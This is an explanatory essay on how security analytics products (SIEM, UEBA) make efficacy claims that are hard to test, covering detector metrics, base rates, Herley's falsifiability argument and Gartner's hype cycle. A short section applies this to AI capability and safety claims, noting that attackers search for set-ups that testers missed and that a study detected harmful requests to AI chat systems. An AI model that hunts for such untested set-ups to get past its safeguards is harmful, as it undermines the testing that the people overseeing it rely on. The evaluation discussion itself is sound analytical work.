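# Lessons from security analytics hype cycles for judging AI capability claims

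## Security products, efficacy claims and what could prove them wrong

Security analytics software searches records of computer and network activity for signs of an attack. Companies have sold it under a succession of product names for more than twenty years, usually with efficacy claims, which are statements that a product achieves a particular result, such as stopping attacks. Buyers could seldom check these claims before paying, and often could not afterwards either. AI developers now publish claims about what their models can do and what they will refuse to do. For both kinds of claim, it is useful to ask what observation would prove them wrong.

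Most security analytics products are sold to security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that investigate alerts within organisations. SOCs do much of their work with SIEM (security information and event management) software, which collects logs from many machines and raises alerts by matching events against rules. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for each person and device and flags departures from it. Endpoint protection runs on a single computer or server and blocks or detects malicious activity there. Antivirus is its oldest form, and in the 2010s vendors sold machine-learning versions as "next-generation antivirus". A security copilot uses a language model to help analysts summarise, investigate and respond. An AI SOC agent uses a language model to triage or investigate alerts with little or no human direction.

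### Measuring a detector

Most of these products do the same basic job. They examine a case (a file, a login, a network connection) and either flag it or let it pass. Suppose a product examines 1,000 files, and 100 of them are malicious:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (caught) | 45 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed) | 855 (rightly ignored) |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the product flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

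A vendor could truthfully advertise "90% detection" for this product even if a third of its alerts were false. Recall is not very useful on its own, because a product that flags every file has a recall of 100%. Precision depends partly on the customer's network, because a larger share of the same detector's alerts will be false where attacks are rarer. On most networks, attacks are far rarer than one case in ten.

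### Why the buyer cannot see efficacy

A SOC sees only the top row of the table. Its analysts investigate the 135 flagged files and find that 90 were malicious, which gives them the precision. Nobody investigates the other 865, so the customer doesn't know how many of those were malicious and can't calculate recall, which is what a vendor is supposed to be promising when it claims "protection". Only someone who already knows which files are malicious can supply the missing number, usually by planting known malicious samples. The result then depends heavily on who picks the samples. In an independent test, the product's maker does not control the samples, the method or the publication.

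A year without a known breach is weak evidence that a security product works. The product may have stopped every attack, nobody may have attacked, or an intruder may be in the network unnoticed, and these cases look alike to the security operations center.

Comparing organisations that use a product with organisations that do not is better, but it often fails too. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). Many defences are backups, which make no difference until the main defence fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers also adapt, and may leave a weakness alone for years because another way in is easier. And many attacks are rare. If one user in a million falls victim to some attack each year, a company with 10,000 staff should expect one case a century, with or without the product.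 Herley estimates that showing a significant difference for such an attack would require observing millions of users for several years.

### Herley's argument

These are practical difficulties, and more data would ease some of them. Herley's main argument concerns claims that no quantity of data could refute. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The argument runs like this:

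1. Take a prediction with no deadline, such as "somebody will guess this six-character password". If somebody guesses it, the prediction has come true. If nobody has guessed it so far, the prediction still stands. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that refutes nothing.
2. To call something secure, in the sense its owner cares about, is to predict that no bad outcome will ever come. People can therefore observe that a thing is insecure, by watching it fail, but they can never observe that it is secure. Herley calls the set of secure things untestable, meaning that no observation ever shows that something belongs to it.
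3. "X is necessary for security" means that every secure thing has X. The only possible counterexample is a secure thing without X. By step 2, nobody can ever point to one, so the claim is unfalsifiable.
4. "X is sufficient for security" means that everything with X is secure. A counterexample is a thing with X that an attacker broke into. That is an ordinary observation, and one is enough.
5. The same evidence seems to support both claims. Anyone who has evidence that X is sufficient can therefore go on to assert that it is necessary, and runs no extra risk of contradiction by doing so.

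Defensive measures therefore accumulate, because a new attack is always a reason to add one and no observation is ever a reason to drop one. Herley's main example is password advice. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another. But a user who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts with 40-bit passwords has to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. The rules also lasted a long time without support. In IEEE's interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that getting passwords wrong was to be expected, but that taking decades to find out was avoidable.

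Defining security as meeting a list of design goals lets anybody verify it, but an attacker can still do something the list left out. Mathematical proof has the same gap. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of code. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof that it keeps information confidential. Four years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes, and it broke the confidentiality guarantee. Spectre violated a property missing from the list the proof covered, that running time must not depend on secret data, so the attack did not depend on a mistake in the proof.

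A softer claim, "X improves security", is still hard to prove wrong. According to Herley, better outcomes among users of X would establish the claim, and worse outcomes would establish the reverse. But comparisons usually find no clear difference, and the defender of X can then always answer that the main defence held, that the attackers went elsewhere, or that the sample was too small. Herley concludes that no conceivable event proves such a claim wrong. That is slightly too strong, since by Herley's own account clearly worse outcomes would count against it. Still, the defender never has to accept that X does nothing, which is the possibility of most interest to a buyer deciding what to cut from a budget.

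### "We stop breaches" and "without this you are exposed"

Herley's argument about security advice applies to marketing with little change. "We stop breaches" is a claim of sufficiency. It is falsifiable in principle, because a single breach at a customer running the product would refute it.

When a product fails, the vendor can reply that the customer configured it wrongly, was running last year's version, had not installed it on the server where the attack began, or had not supplied the right logs. Any of these may be true, and sometimes they are the whole explanation, but the vendor adds the condition after the failure. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Scotsmen who go without sugar count as support for the claim, but one who takes sugar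 can't refute it because nobody has fixed what "true" means. "Properly configured" can make a claim in a security contract impossible to refute in the same way. The claim would still be worth something if the vendor had written down the required settings, version and data sources at the time of sale, because the customer could then check the excuse.

"Without this you are exposed" is a claim of necessity. A company that has gone ten years without the product and seen no harm does not refute it, because a breach may come next week or may already have happened unnoticed. If the seller weakens the claim to "without this, attackers could get in", it is true of any security measure. If the seller retreats further and calls the product "best practice", then in Herley's view the seller is no longer claiming anything. Herley and van Oorschot apply the point to antivirus software. They call the scientific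 evidence for using it thin, and they reject the statement that it is "necessary for security" because other defences might do as well or better.

The first slogan calls for a search for counterexamples and a written list of conditions. A buyer can't test the second, so it makes sense to ask the seller for another claim.

The argument has limits, some of which matter for products. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but victims of a quiet intrusion often do not. Only a discovered breach can refute a claim of sufficiency, so even these claims are harder to refute than step 4 suggests. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. Herley says that the password rules may have value, and that the problem is the lack of any feedback about whether they do. Herley and van Oorschot also concede that people can disagree about what counts as a falsification. Karl Popper,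 the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, once declared Darwinism untestable and later retracted the claim.

The most important limit is that refuting a claim may not help anybody choose a product. No product stops everything, so "we stop breaches", read literally, is false of all of them. A product that misses one attack in twenty may still be an excellent purchase. Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish slip through every net. Böhme advises looking for the fish that got through, repairing both the system and the tool that missed it, and starting again. It is more useful for a buyer to know how often a product fails, and on what.

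### Turning a slogan into a test

Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference under those conditions counts as a refutation. The conditions must be definite, which rules out "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough.

A testable version of the slogan "protects you from ransomware" (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) might read: "Over the next twelve months, on Windows laptops running version 8 with default settings, the product will block at least 95% of new ransomware samples collected by an outside laboratory and wrongly block no more than one harmless program in 10,000."

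With a time limit, the vendor can't reply that the benefit has not shown up yet. Step 1 of Herley's argument also no longer applies, because it holds only for predictions without a deadline. Naming the threat, the version and the settings rules out most excuses about configuration, and stops the vendor from deciding later that the attack that got through was of a different kind. The stated error rate gives people something to measure, in place of a promise that a single failure would break. If the laboratory runs 1,000 samples, a product that really blocks 95% should miss about 50, though chance could make that 40 or 60. Missing 90 would be strong evidence against the claim. The limit on false alarms is needed because a product that blocked every program would pass the first half of the test.

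Vendors have some good reasons to avoid sentences like this one. Attackers change their methods within the year, and a figure measured on one laboratory's samples may not hold on a customer's network. Vendors and laboratories have also fought bitterly over whose samples are fair. But the narrow claim can be publicly proven wrong, so a vendor who makes it takes a risk that it could avoid by using the slogan.

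### Capability claims and safety claims

The same logic applies to claims about AI systems. A capability claim is a claim that a system can do something, such as find an unknown flaw in a web browser. It is true if the system does it in at least one set-up, so one real demonstration establishes it. Failed attempts do not refute it, because the system might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or more computing time. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, and a failure after weak elicitation is very little evidence of inability.

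A safety claim states that a system will not do something in any set-up, for example that a model will not help anyone build a weapon. One failure therefore refutes it, but no number of clean tests can prove it. Herley's asymmetry is the same, because "this system is secure" is a safety claim and "this system is insecure" is in effect a capability claim about attackers.

Each form of claim is the denial of the other, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. "AI cannot do this" has the logical form of a safety claim, though it may sound like a cautious remark about capability. It covers every model and every set-up, so a single success disproves it. Sceptics who say it therefore have more to prove than a developer who says "our model did this once, and here is the record".

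In a sales demonstration, a vendor shows the product catching an attack the vendor chose. This establishes only that the product can catch that attack, but the audience leaves believing something about its recall, the share of attacks it catches. Similarly, an AI system that solved a problem once in a thousand tries has shown that it can solve the problem, not that it usually does, although one success is enough for some purposes, such as finding a way into a bank's systems.

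Clean tests can support a safety claim about a failure rate. If a system fails in none of *n* independent trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials support a rate below about one in 1,000. This calculation assumes that future use resembles the trials, but attackers do not choose requests at random. They look for a set-up that the testers missed, and once one of them finds it, they can use it every time.

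### The hype cycle, and whether technologies follow it

Buyers who cannot measure a product may instead ask how mature its class of technology is. The best-known guide is the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Gartner describes five phases. In the Innovation Trigger, a technology gets publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, there are a few success stories and many failures. In the Trough of Disillusionment, interest falls and some suppliers fail. On the Slope of Enlightenment, later versions appear and companies learn where the technology helps. At the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream adoption takes off.

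*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a guide for Gartner's clients, explains how the hype cycle chart works. The vertical axis is visibility and the horizontal axis is maturity. Analysts place each technology by consensus, and in the early phases they rely more on how much hype it gets than on how mature it seems. A normal technology takes five to eight years to cross the chart, and the plateau begins when about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology. Linden and Fenn say most technologies follow the hype cycle, because the people involved stay the same even as the technology changes.

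That is an empirical claim, but the guide allows so many exceptions that it is difficult to think of a history that would count against the model. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle many times; artificial intelligence was one of the examples in 2003. "Ghosts" get stuck, usually in the trough, and "extinct" technologies die before the plateau. Others disappear into larger products, or split, or merge and come back under a new name, as machine learning and regression models did when they became "data mining". All of these things do happen. But the last exception also lets a product return to the start of the chart through category relabelling, which means selling an existing or slightly changed technique under a new product name, so that its earlier record no longer seems to apply.

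Researchers who have checked the hype cycle curve against data mostly doubt it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found mismatches with Gartner's reports. They suggest studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries of expectation without necessarily keeping the model. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), on internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, concludes that the patterns vary a lot. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) is more sympathetic. It concedes that earlier work had hardly verified the curve, then offers its own theory and a rough match to publications on organic light-emitting diodes.

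The main evidence on the other side is a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that the study found most of them followed the general structure and passed through all five stages. How much this conflicts with the other results depends on how loosely one reads "general structure", since nobody disputes that many inventions attract praise, then complaints, then ordinary use.

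Michael Mullany, a venture capital investor, reviewed twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts to check how their forecasts turned out. His firm, Icon Ventures, summarizes the result as "Not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020) lists among the findings that many technologies died and that major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. Both findings make the chart less reliable for forecasting, though Gartner now calls it "an objective map". A buyer who sees a product in the trough and expects the slope to follow is assuming that the product will survive.

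Gartner's hype cycle had placed generative AI past the peak and on the way down. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez compared that placement with venture capital investment, start-up formation, web traffic, Google searches and media coverage. Media attention fluctuated, and web traffic dipped for some months in 2023, but overall they found growth where the model predicted decline. That counts against the forecast, but it does not show that the products work as their sellers say, because investment and search traffic measure money and attention. Gartner's chart does not measure efficacy either. A class of security products can reach 30% adoption, and with it the chart's plateau, without anyone having measured how many attacks those products miss.

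## SIEM: finding attacks by correlating logs

An attack often leaves traces in several logs, none of which looks alarming alone. The correlation rules in SIEM software are meant to connect these traces. Each rule describes a pattern of events that its author expects a particular kind of attack to produce.

### From log lines to an alert

Suppose an attacker is guessing the password of an employee with the username akhan. A Linux server writes "Failed password for akhan from 203.0.113.9". A Windows machine records the same kind of failure as event number 4625, with the name and address in separate fields. The SIEM first normalises these records, which means translating them into one format:

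| Time | User | Source address | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | akhan | 203.0.113.9 | login | failure |
| 02:14:12 | akhan | 203.0.113.9 | login | failure |
| (eight more failures) | akhan | 203.0.113.9 | login | failure |
| 02:16:31 | akhan | 203.0.113.9 | login | success |

This step discards detail. One early product, netForensics, reduced thousands of different events to about 100 types, according to eWeek's *NetForensics Gets a Face-Lift*.

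A rule then sets conditions on the fields and a time window. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an account has ten failed logins within five minutes, and then a successful login within ten minutes from an address it has not used in the past 30 days. The software keeps a running count of failures for each account. When a login succeeds after the tenth failure, the software looks up the account's earlier addresses, and if this one is new, it merges the eleven events into one alert.

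More elaborate systems also check whether the attack could have worked. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*, by Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, gives the example of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers. If it attacks a Linux machine running Apache, the attack is real but cannot succeed, so the system can lower the alert's priority.

The login rule is useful because people mistype passwords every day and log in from new places every week, but seldom do both in this order. It still flags an employee who has forgotten a password in a hotel. It misses an attacker who guesses nine times and then waits, and one who has stolen the password and gets in at the first attempt. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more legitimate users. The rule can't detect attacks on a server that isn't connected to the SIEM.

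### What the vendors promised

ArcSight, a Californian company, was an early leader. ArcSight (2002) announced version 2.0 of its software, saying customers could process millions of events a day while "precisely identifying the true threats and attacks". In a brochure from around 2006, the company promised to "boil down millions of security events to the meaningful few", to eliminate false positives, and to let a company handle ten times as many threats with no extra staff. Cisco said in 2005 that its competing product, MARS, could reduce millions of events to "a handful of actual reported network incidents".

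None of the three documents gives a figure for attacks missed. Cisco came closest by stating that MARS's built-in rules identify "a majority" of several kinds of attack, but it did not say how this was established. The usual evidence was a satisfied customer, but Help Net Security's *Sandia National Laboratories Selects Arcsight To Consolidate Security Infrastructure* reproduces a press release with a drafting note, "Sentence on how UBoC is using ArcSight", in place of the customer's story.

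### Ten million events, twenty incidents

Imagine a company whose systems record ten million events in a day, during which attackers carry out five separate attacks. Three products each reduce the ten million events to twenty incidents:

| | Reduction | Real attacks among the 20 | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 99.9998% | 5 | 0 |
| Product B | 99.9998% | 1 | 4 |
| Product C | 99.9998% | 0 | 5 |

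Product C could be a program that picks twenty events at random. All three vendors can truthfully advertise a reduction of 500,000 to one, and any of them could double that ratio by showing only ten incidents, whether or not the ten it dropped were real attacks. Analysts using Product B investigate twenty incidents, find one real attack, never see the other four, and may well conclude that the product works.

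The ratio is a useful measure of workload, because a small team can investigate twenty incidents in a day but can't read ten million log lines. Much of the merging is also harmless, since one attacker probing a network can set off thousands of alerts that belong together. But the ratio depends on the traffic as well as the product. Valeur and colleagues ran one correlation tool on several datasets and found that the effectiveness of each stage depended heavily on the data. One dataset, from a US Air Force research network, contained no successful attacks as far as they knew, so a large reduction there could not have shown that the tool finds them.

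### Who has counted the misses

The simplest way to count the attacks a system misses is to stage the attacks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored such an exercise in 2002, so the method was available when ArcSight was making its early promises. Valeur and colleagues report that the testers built a network of 59 machines, simulated ordinary web and mail traffic, and ran 14 different attacks several times. *Validation of sensor alert correlators* (Tinnel, Kewley Ryder and colleagues, 2003) calls the exercise the first experimental validation of correlation systems.

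Most of the evidence available to buyers came from magazine reviews, which were independent and often harsh but didn't measure what share of attacks a product caught. *SIMplicity* (Snyder, 2004) fed live data to five products and set them 20 tasks, such as spotting forbidden file transfers. Only ArcSight completed the hardest task, identifying worm-infested sites from internet lines that kept going up and down. Network Computing's *Security Information Management Products* (2006) invited 13 vendors to a months-long trial. Eight took part, and Cisco was among those that declined. The reviewers scored features, price and ease of use, and did not report how many of a known set of attacks each product detected.

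Research on working SOCs has the same problem. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined network detection rules against 42 real incidents and measured how many false alarms each rule caused per day. It deliberately did not define a measure of missed attacks, because nobody expects one rule to catch everything and coverage comes from the whole set. That is reasonable for a single rule, but the 42 incidents came from the SOC's own records, so they could not include an attack that nobody noticed.

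*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested automatically generated rules on 50 harmful requests to AI chat systems that had not been used to make the rules. The first version of the rules looked only for keywords and caught none. An improved version caught 30 in a test program that used synthetic logs, and 15 when the researchers replayed the attacks through a real SIEM. These results are limited evidence of how well SIEM rules detect break-ins to company networks, but they show that a rule can catch far fewer attacks in a real SIEM than in a test program.

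In the 2026 survey of SOCs by SANS, a security training organisation, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, which was the most common measure for the tenth year running. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, points out that a rising count could mean a better SOC or more attacks.

### The changing names

SIEM grew out of disappointment with intrusion detection systems, which watched network traffic for signs of attack and overwhelmed their owners with false alarms. In June 2003 Richard Stiennon, an analyst at Gartner, called them "a market failure" and predicted that they would be obsolete by 2005 (Bekker, 2003, in *Gartner*). Vendors were by then promoting "intrusion prevention" instead, which Stiennon said had also stalled. He recommended better firewalls, although ITBusiness.ca also quotes him as expecting prevention to replace detection.

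Intrusion prevention did add the ability to drop malicious traffic as well as report it. But it still had to recognise that traffic, and mistakes now did more harm because a false alarm could block a genuine customer. A year after the verdict, vendors reported that banks were reluctant to let the new products block anything (Sterlicchi, 2004, *IDS and Gartner*).

Gartner soon softened its position. TaoSecurity's *Gartner's New Take on IDS* (2003) quotes an article in which Gartner's analysts told companies to keep detecting intrusions but to deal with the many false alarms by buying additional "security management products" to reduce and correlate alarms. A report under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, also linked such products to intrusion detection, describing ArcSight's software as an "intrusion detection system (IDS) analyzer".

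The sorting products then had two labels. Security information management (SIM) meant storing logs and producing compliance reports, and security event management (SEM) meant monitoring events as they happened. Gartner combined the two labels as "SIEM" in 2005, according to Core Security's *What Is SIEM?*. The name described a real merger of functions, but by 2013 reviewers at SC Media found that what went into a SIEM was "not quite so well-defined".

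In 2002, ArcSight called version 2.0 of its product "next-generation" because it weighed each alarm by the value of the target and whether the target was vulnerable. ArcSight (2007) used the term again for version 4.0, which linked events to users and their roles. In 2012 Hewlett-Packard, which by then owned ArcSight, announced version 6.0c with a faster engine for storing and retrieving events. Hewlett-Packard said in the release, reposted by Press Release Watch (2012), that "traditional" SIEM systems "lack the ability to identify true security threats". ArcSight had advertised that ability for version 2.0 ten years earlier.

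SIEM vendors later incorporated user behaviour analytics, and IBM now describes SIEM as using AI to automate much of an analyst's manual work. Some of this is new, since statistical methods can flag behaviour for which nobody wrote a rule, though ArcSight already offered moving averages to track unusual behaviour in 2002. Every version still depends on receiving the right logs and on a person or model to define what is suspicious. Renaming the software also doesn't help customers see what it missed.

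Gartner's forecasts were only partly right. Firewalls did absorb much of intrusion detection, but Gartner's *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* still described the absorption as under way in 2019 (Lawson and Watts, 2019). Gartner's spending advice also reversed. In 2003 Stiennon doubted the value of telling a company about a hacker after the fact. By 2014 a Gartner analyst was telling companies to cut spending on intrusion prevention and anti-malware in favour of detection and response, according to Rapid7 (2014), which was recommending its own product. Attackers had changed in those eleven years, so both pieces of advice may have been sound when given.

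### "It was badly deployed"

When a SIEM misses an attack, people who defend the product usually say that the customer tuned it badly or had too few people to run it, and there is good evidence that this happens. Snyder wrote that "out of the box" the products were "pretty useless", and that a full week of tuning was not enough to get their full value. Network Computing's reviewers kept getting false alarms about a worm outbreak from ArcSight's standard rules, and traced them to an employee opening web pages quickly. The alarms stopped after they adjusted the rules.

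Staff matter as well. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations at once. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at a water utility isolated infected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while at a government body thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The comparison is unusually direct, but it covers only two organisations, and the attacks tested each SOC as a whole, not its SIEM alone.

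The SANS survey offers a number. Respondents' satisfaction with their technology averaged 2.76 in SOCs with skilled staff and 2.14 in "low-capability" ones, on a scale that appears to run to 4. Crowley concludes that low satisfaction is "rarely about product quality". That is more than the figures can support:

- They cover security tools in general, and only about 150 of the 444 respondents answered that part of the survey.
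- Crowley attaches the 2.76 to SOCs with skilled staff in one passage and to SOCs that "ingest all data into the SIEM" in another. A year earlier, Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, had criticised SOCs for doing this without a plan.
- Satisfaction isn't detection. A skilled team may be happier with its tools and still have no idea what they miss.
- Respondents rated endpoint detection above every other tool, SIEM included. If SOCs are happier with one product than another, staff skill can't be the whole explanation.

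Crowley would respond to the last point that some tools require more than a team can give. That is plausible, but the work a product requires is part of the product. ArcSight had advertised immediate value and no extra headcount, and a vendor that sells software as a way to save staff can't fairly blame its failure on understaffing.

Some failures also fit the defence less well. CISA (2023) described an attack exercise at a large infrastructure organisation with a "mature cyber posture". The organisation detected none of the activity, even when the attackers tried to provoke a response. Someone could still defend the claim that a well-run SOC catches intruders by replying that the posture was not mature after all. But if the only proof of good tuning is that the system caught the attack, no failure could refute the claim that a well-tuned SIEM catches attacks.

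The remedy is again to specify in advance which logs the customer must connect, which rules must be running, how many analysts must be on duty and how many hours of tuning the system needs. If an outside team then staged attacks on customers who met these conditions, a poor result would count against the product. Buyers would also learn the product's full cost, including staff.

### What SIEM did deliver

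SIEM does find attacks. In the 2026 SANS survey, 78% of respondents said that automated SIEM alerts trigger a response from their team, second only to endpoint alerts at 86%. This shows that teams use the alerts, but not how many attacks the alerts miss or how many alerts are false.

The more certain benefit of SIEM was having logs in one place. Before SIEM, investigators tracing what an intruder had touched might have to log in to dozens of machines and read logs in as many formats. With SIEM, they could search a single store, if it held the right logs and had kept them long enough. Snyder, who was very critical of the products' alerts, judged that any of the five would be adequate for a buyer who wanted one place to keep data and produce reports.

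The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, had led auditors to demand that firms keep their logs for longer. Amrit Williams, a Gartner analyst, told Baseline that many clients cited pressure from auditors as a reason for buying SIEM systems, which cost between $100,000 and $500,000. The ArcSight brochure advertised more than 350 report templates alongside its promises about true threats. A customer could check the claim about reports on the first day by running one.

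## User behaviour analytics: detecting insiders by unusual activity

A correlation rule catches only the kinds of attack its author thought of. It is especially weak against insiders (employees who misuse their access) and outsiders who log in with an employee's stolen password, because in both cases the account has permission for everything it does. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) looks for unusual activity instead, so nobody has to describe the attack beforehand.

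### From a baseline to a risk score

*Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018), written for Gartner's clients, describes how the products work. The software takes in records of logins, file access and web traffic, often from the customer's SIEM. It also uses the staff directory, and sometimes the personnel database, to identify each person's job. Many products then need at least 30 days of data, and some need 90, to work out a baseline of normal behaviour.

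Suppose the software has watched an accountant for 60 days. For each measurement it has calculated an average and a standard deviation (the typical size of the day-to-day variation). It has done the same for a peer group of twelve other accountants. Then comes an odd Tuesday:

| | Accountant's normal day | Peer group's normal day | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 40, give or take 10 | 50, give or take 20 | 130 |
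| First login | 08:50, give or take 20 minutes | 08:40, give or take 30 minutes | 06:10 |
| Data sent to outside sites | 5 MB, give or take 5 MB | 10 MB, give or take 10 MB | 400 MB |

The accountant opened 90 files more than usual, which is nine of the accountant's own standard deviations but only four of the peer group's. Comparing the accountant with peers helps rule out some innocent causes, because someone who takes on a new task may break with old habits but still behave like other accountants. On this Tuesday, all three measurements are far from both baselines. The software converts each deviation into points and adds them up, giving a score of perhaps 85 out of 100.

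An analyst sees a list of users sorted by score. The accountant's entry shows a timeline of the unusual events and a comparison with colleagues. The analyst then has to find out whether there was a good reason for them, perhaps by asking the accountant's manager.

Commercial products use more elaborate statistics than this, and some adjust their models when analysts mark alerts as false. Customers often can't inspect the formula. Sadowski and colleagues found that few products let customers change the variables in their machine-learning models, though this was becoming more common.

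A score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance that the accountant is a thief, because the calculation did not use the number of people with such scores who turned out to be thieves. A sorted list also has somebody at the top even on a day without an attack. A vendor could make the score testable by stating, for example, that at least one in five users who score above 90 will turn out to be malicious or to have had their account stolen.

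### The gap between unusual and malicious

Software that has learned only from normal activity can't distinguish an accountant stealing files from one preparing for an audit. It also misses theft that looks like routine work. A salesperson who copies the customer list before joining a competitor may have opened that list every working day for years. If someone was already stealing when monitoring began, the theft becomes part of the baseline. Sadowski and colleagues add that administrators and software developers work so irregularly that profiling was "still not sufficiently proven" for them, and administrators often have the most access to abuse.

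The better UEBA products look for particular combinations of unusual behaviour, such as a large download followed by an upload. Vectra, a competing vendor, complained that UEBA treats all unusual behaviour as bad, which is unfair to these products. But somebody has to choose the combinations, so a product that relies on them still depends partly on hand-written rules.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained much of this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), before the term UEBA existed. Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network intrusion, but organisations used very few. Sommer and Paxson argued that this was partly because machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding meaningful novelties. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector trains only on ordinary activity,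 so its designers must assume that whatever doesn't fit is malicious.

Mistakes also do more harm in security. An online shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a security analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and one missed attack can be a disaster. Normal traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common. A detector reports a statistical deviation, but its operator needs to know what happened and whether it broke local policy. Researchers could easily overlook these problems because they seldom had realistic data to test on. Sommer and Paxson advised them to aim at one narrow, well-defined threat and to find out both how often a detector works and why, rather than to give up on anomaly detection.

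### The base-rate calculation

Even a detector that is rarely wrong about any one person can produce mostly false alarms. A company with 10,000 staff produces one million user-days in 100 working days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. Suppose that ten of those user-days are malicious, and that the detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

It flags 99% of the ten malicious days, or 9.9. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Precision is therefore 9.9 out of roughly 10,010, or 0.1%. Here is the same detector with a false positive rate a hundred times lower:

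| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user-days flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless user-days flagged | 10,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 9% |
| False alerts per working day | 100 | 1 |

A vendor could fairly describe the detector in the left-hand column as right 99% of the time. But if each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the company needs more than four full-time analysts to find one malicious user-day every two weeks. Raising recall to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alert in that time. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of all alerts to be real.

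This was already known when UEBA came on the market. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated the effect for a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 0.1% instead lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can do, and predicted that staff who see mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, even if they have time to check each one.

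That prediction may be too gloomy for insider threats. One false alert a day is a light load, and a bank might accept investigating ten innocent people to find one thief, despite the burden on those ten. The calculation also treats every day separately. A thief may act for weeks, and the software needs to catch only one of those days or can combine evidence from all of them. But somebody who has just changed jobs within the company also behaves unusually for weeks.

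A buyer must ask for the false positive rate and the recall the vendor measured at the same alert threshold. A false positive rate is as easy to fake as recall, since a product that flags nobody has no false positives. The buyer also needs to know what the rate is a percentage of. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Facade*, a paper on Google's own insider-threat detector, that a rate of 0.1% sounds low but would give a company logging ten million events a day 10,000 false alerts daily. Buyers can multiply the rate by their own daily number of cases to find the workload from false alerts.

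### Tests on simulated employees

Companies rarely share records of their employees' behaviour, so most published tests use invented employees. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the usual source, the CERT insider-threat dataset. The dataset was made for a DARPA research programme and simulates 500 days of logs from every workstation in a large organisation. Each imaginary employee has a personality, friends and a level of job satisfaction. In one scenario, a team member who keeps their job after layoffs becomes unhappy, starts arriving late and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

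Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that their choices of parameters were "largely ad hoc" and that the data were much cleaner than the real records the programme later used. They say the data can be used to confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not that those employees are more likely to be thieves. At best, a good result shows that a detector finds threats that match the data makers' ideas of normal and malicious behaviour.

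Many researchers have used the CERT dataset to rank detectors anyway. *ADSAGE* (2020) found their results hard to compare because the studies used different measures and different parts of the data. The highest-scoring method used only a small part of the data and relied on knowing whether an employee would later quit, which an employer can't know at the time. Another method caught 86% of threats with a false positive rate of 20%, or 200,000 false alarms per million samples.

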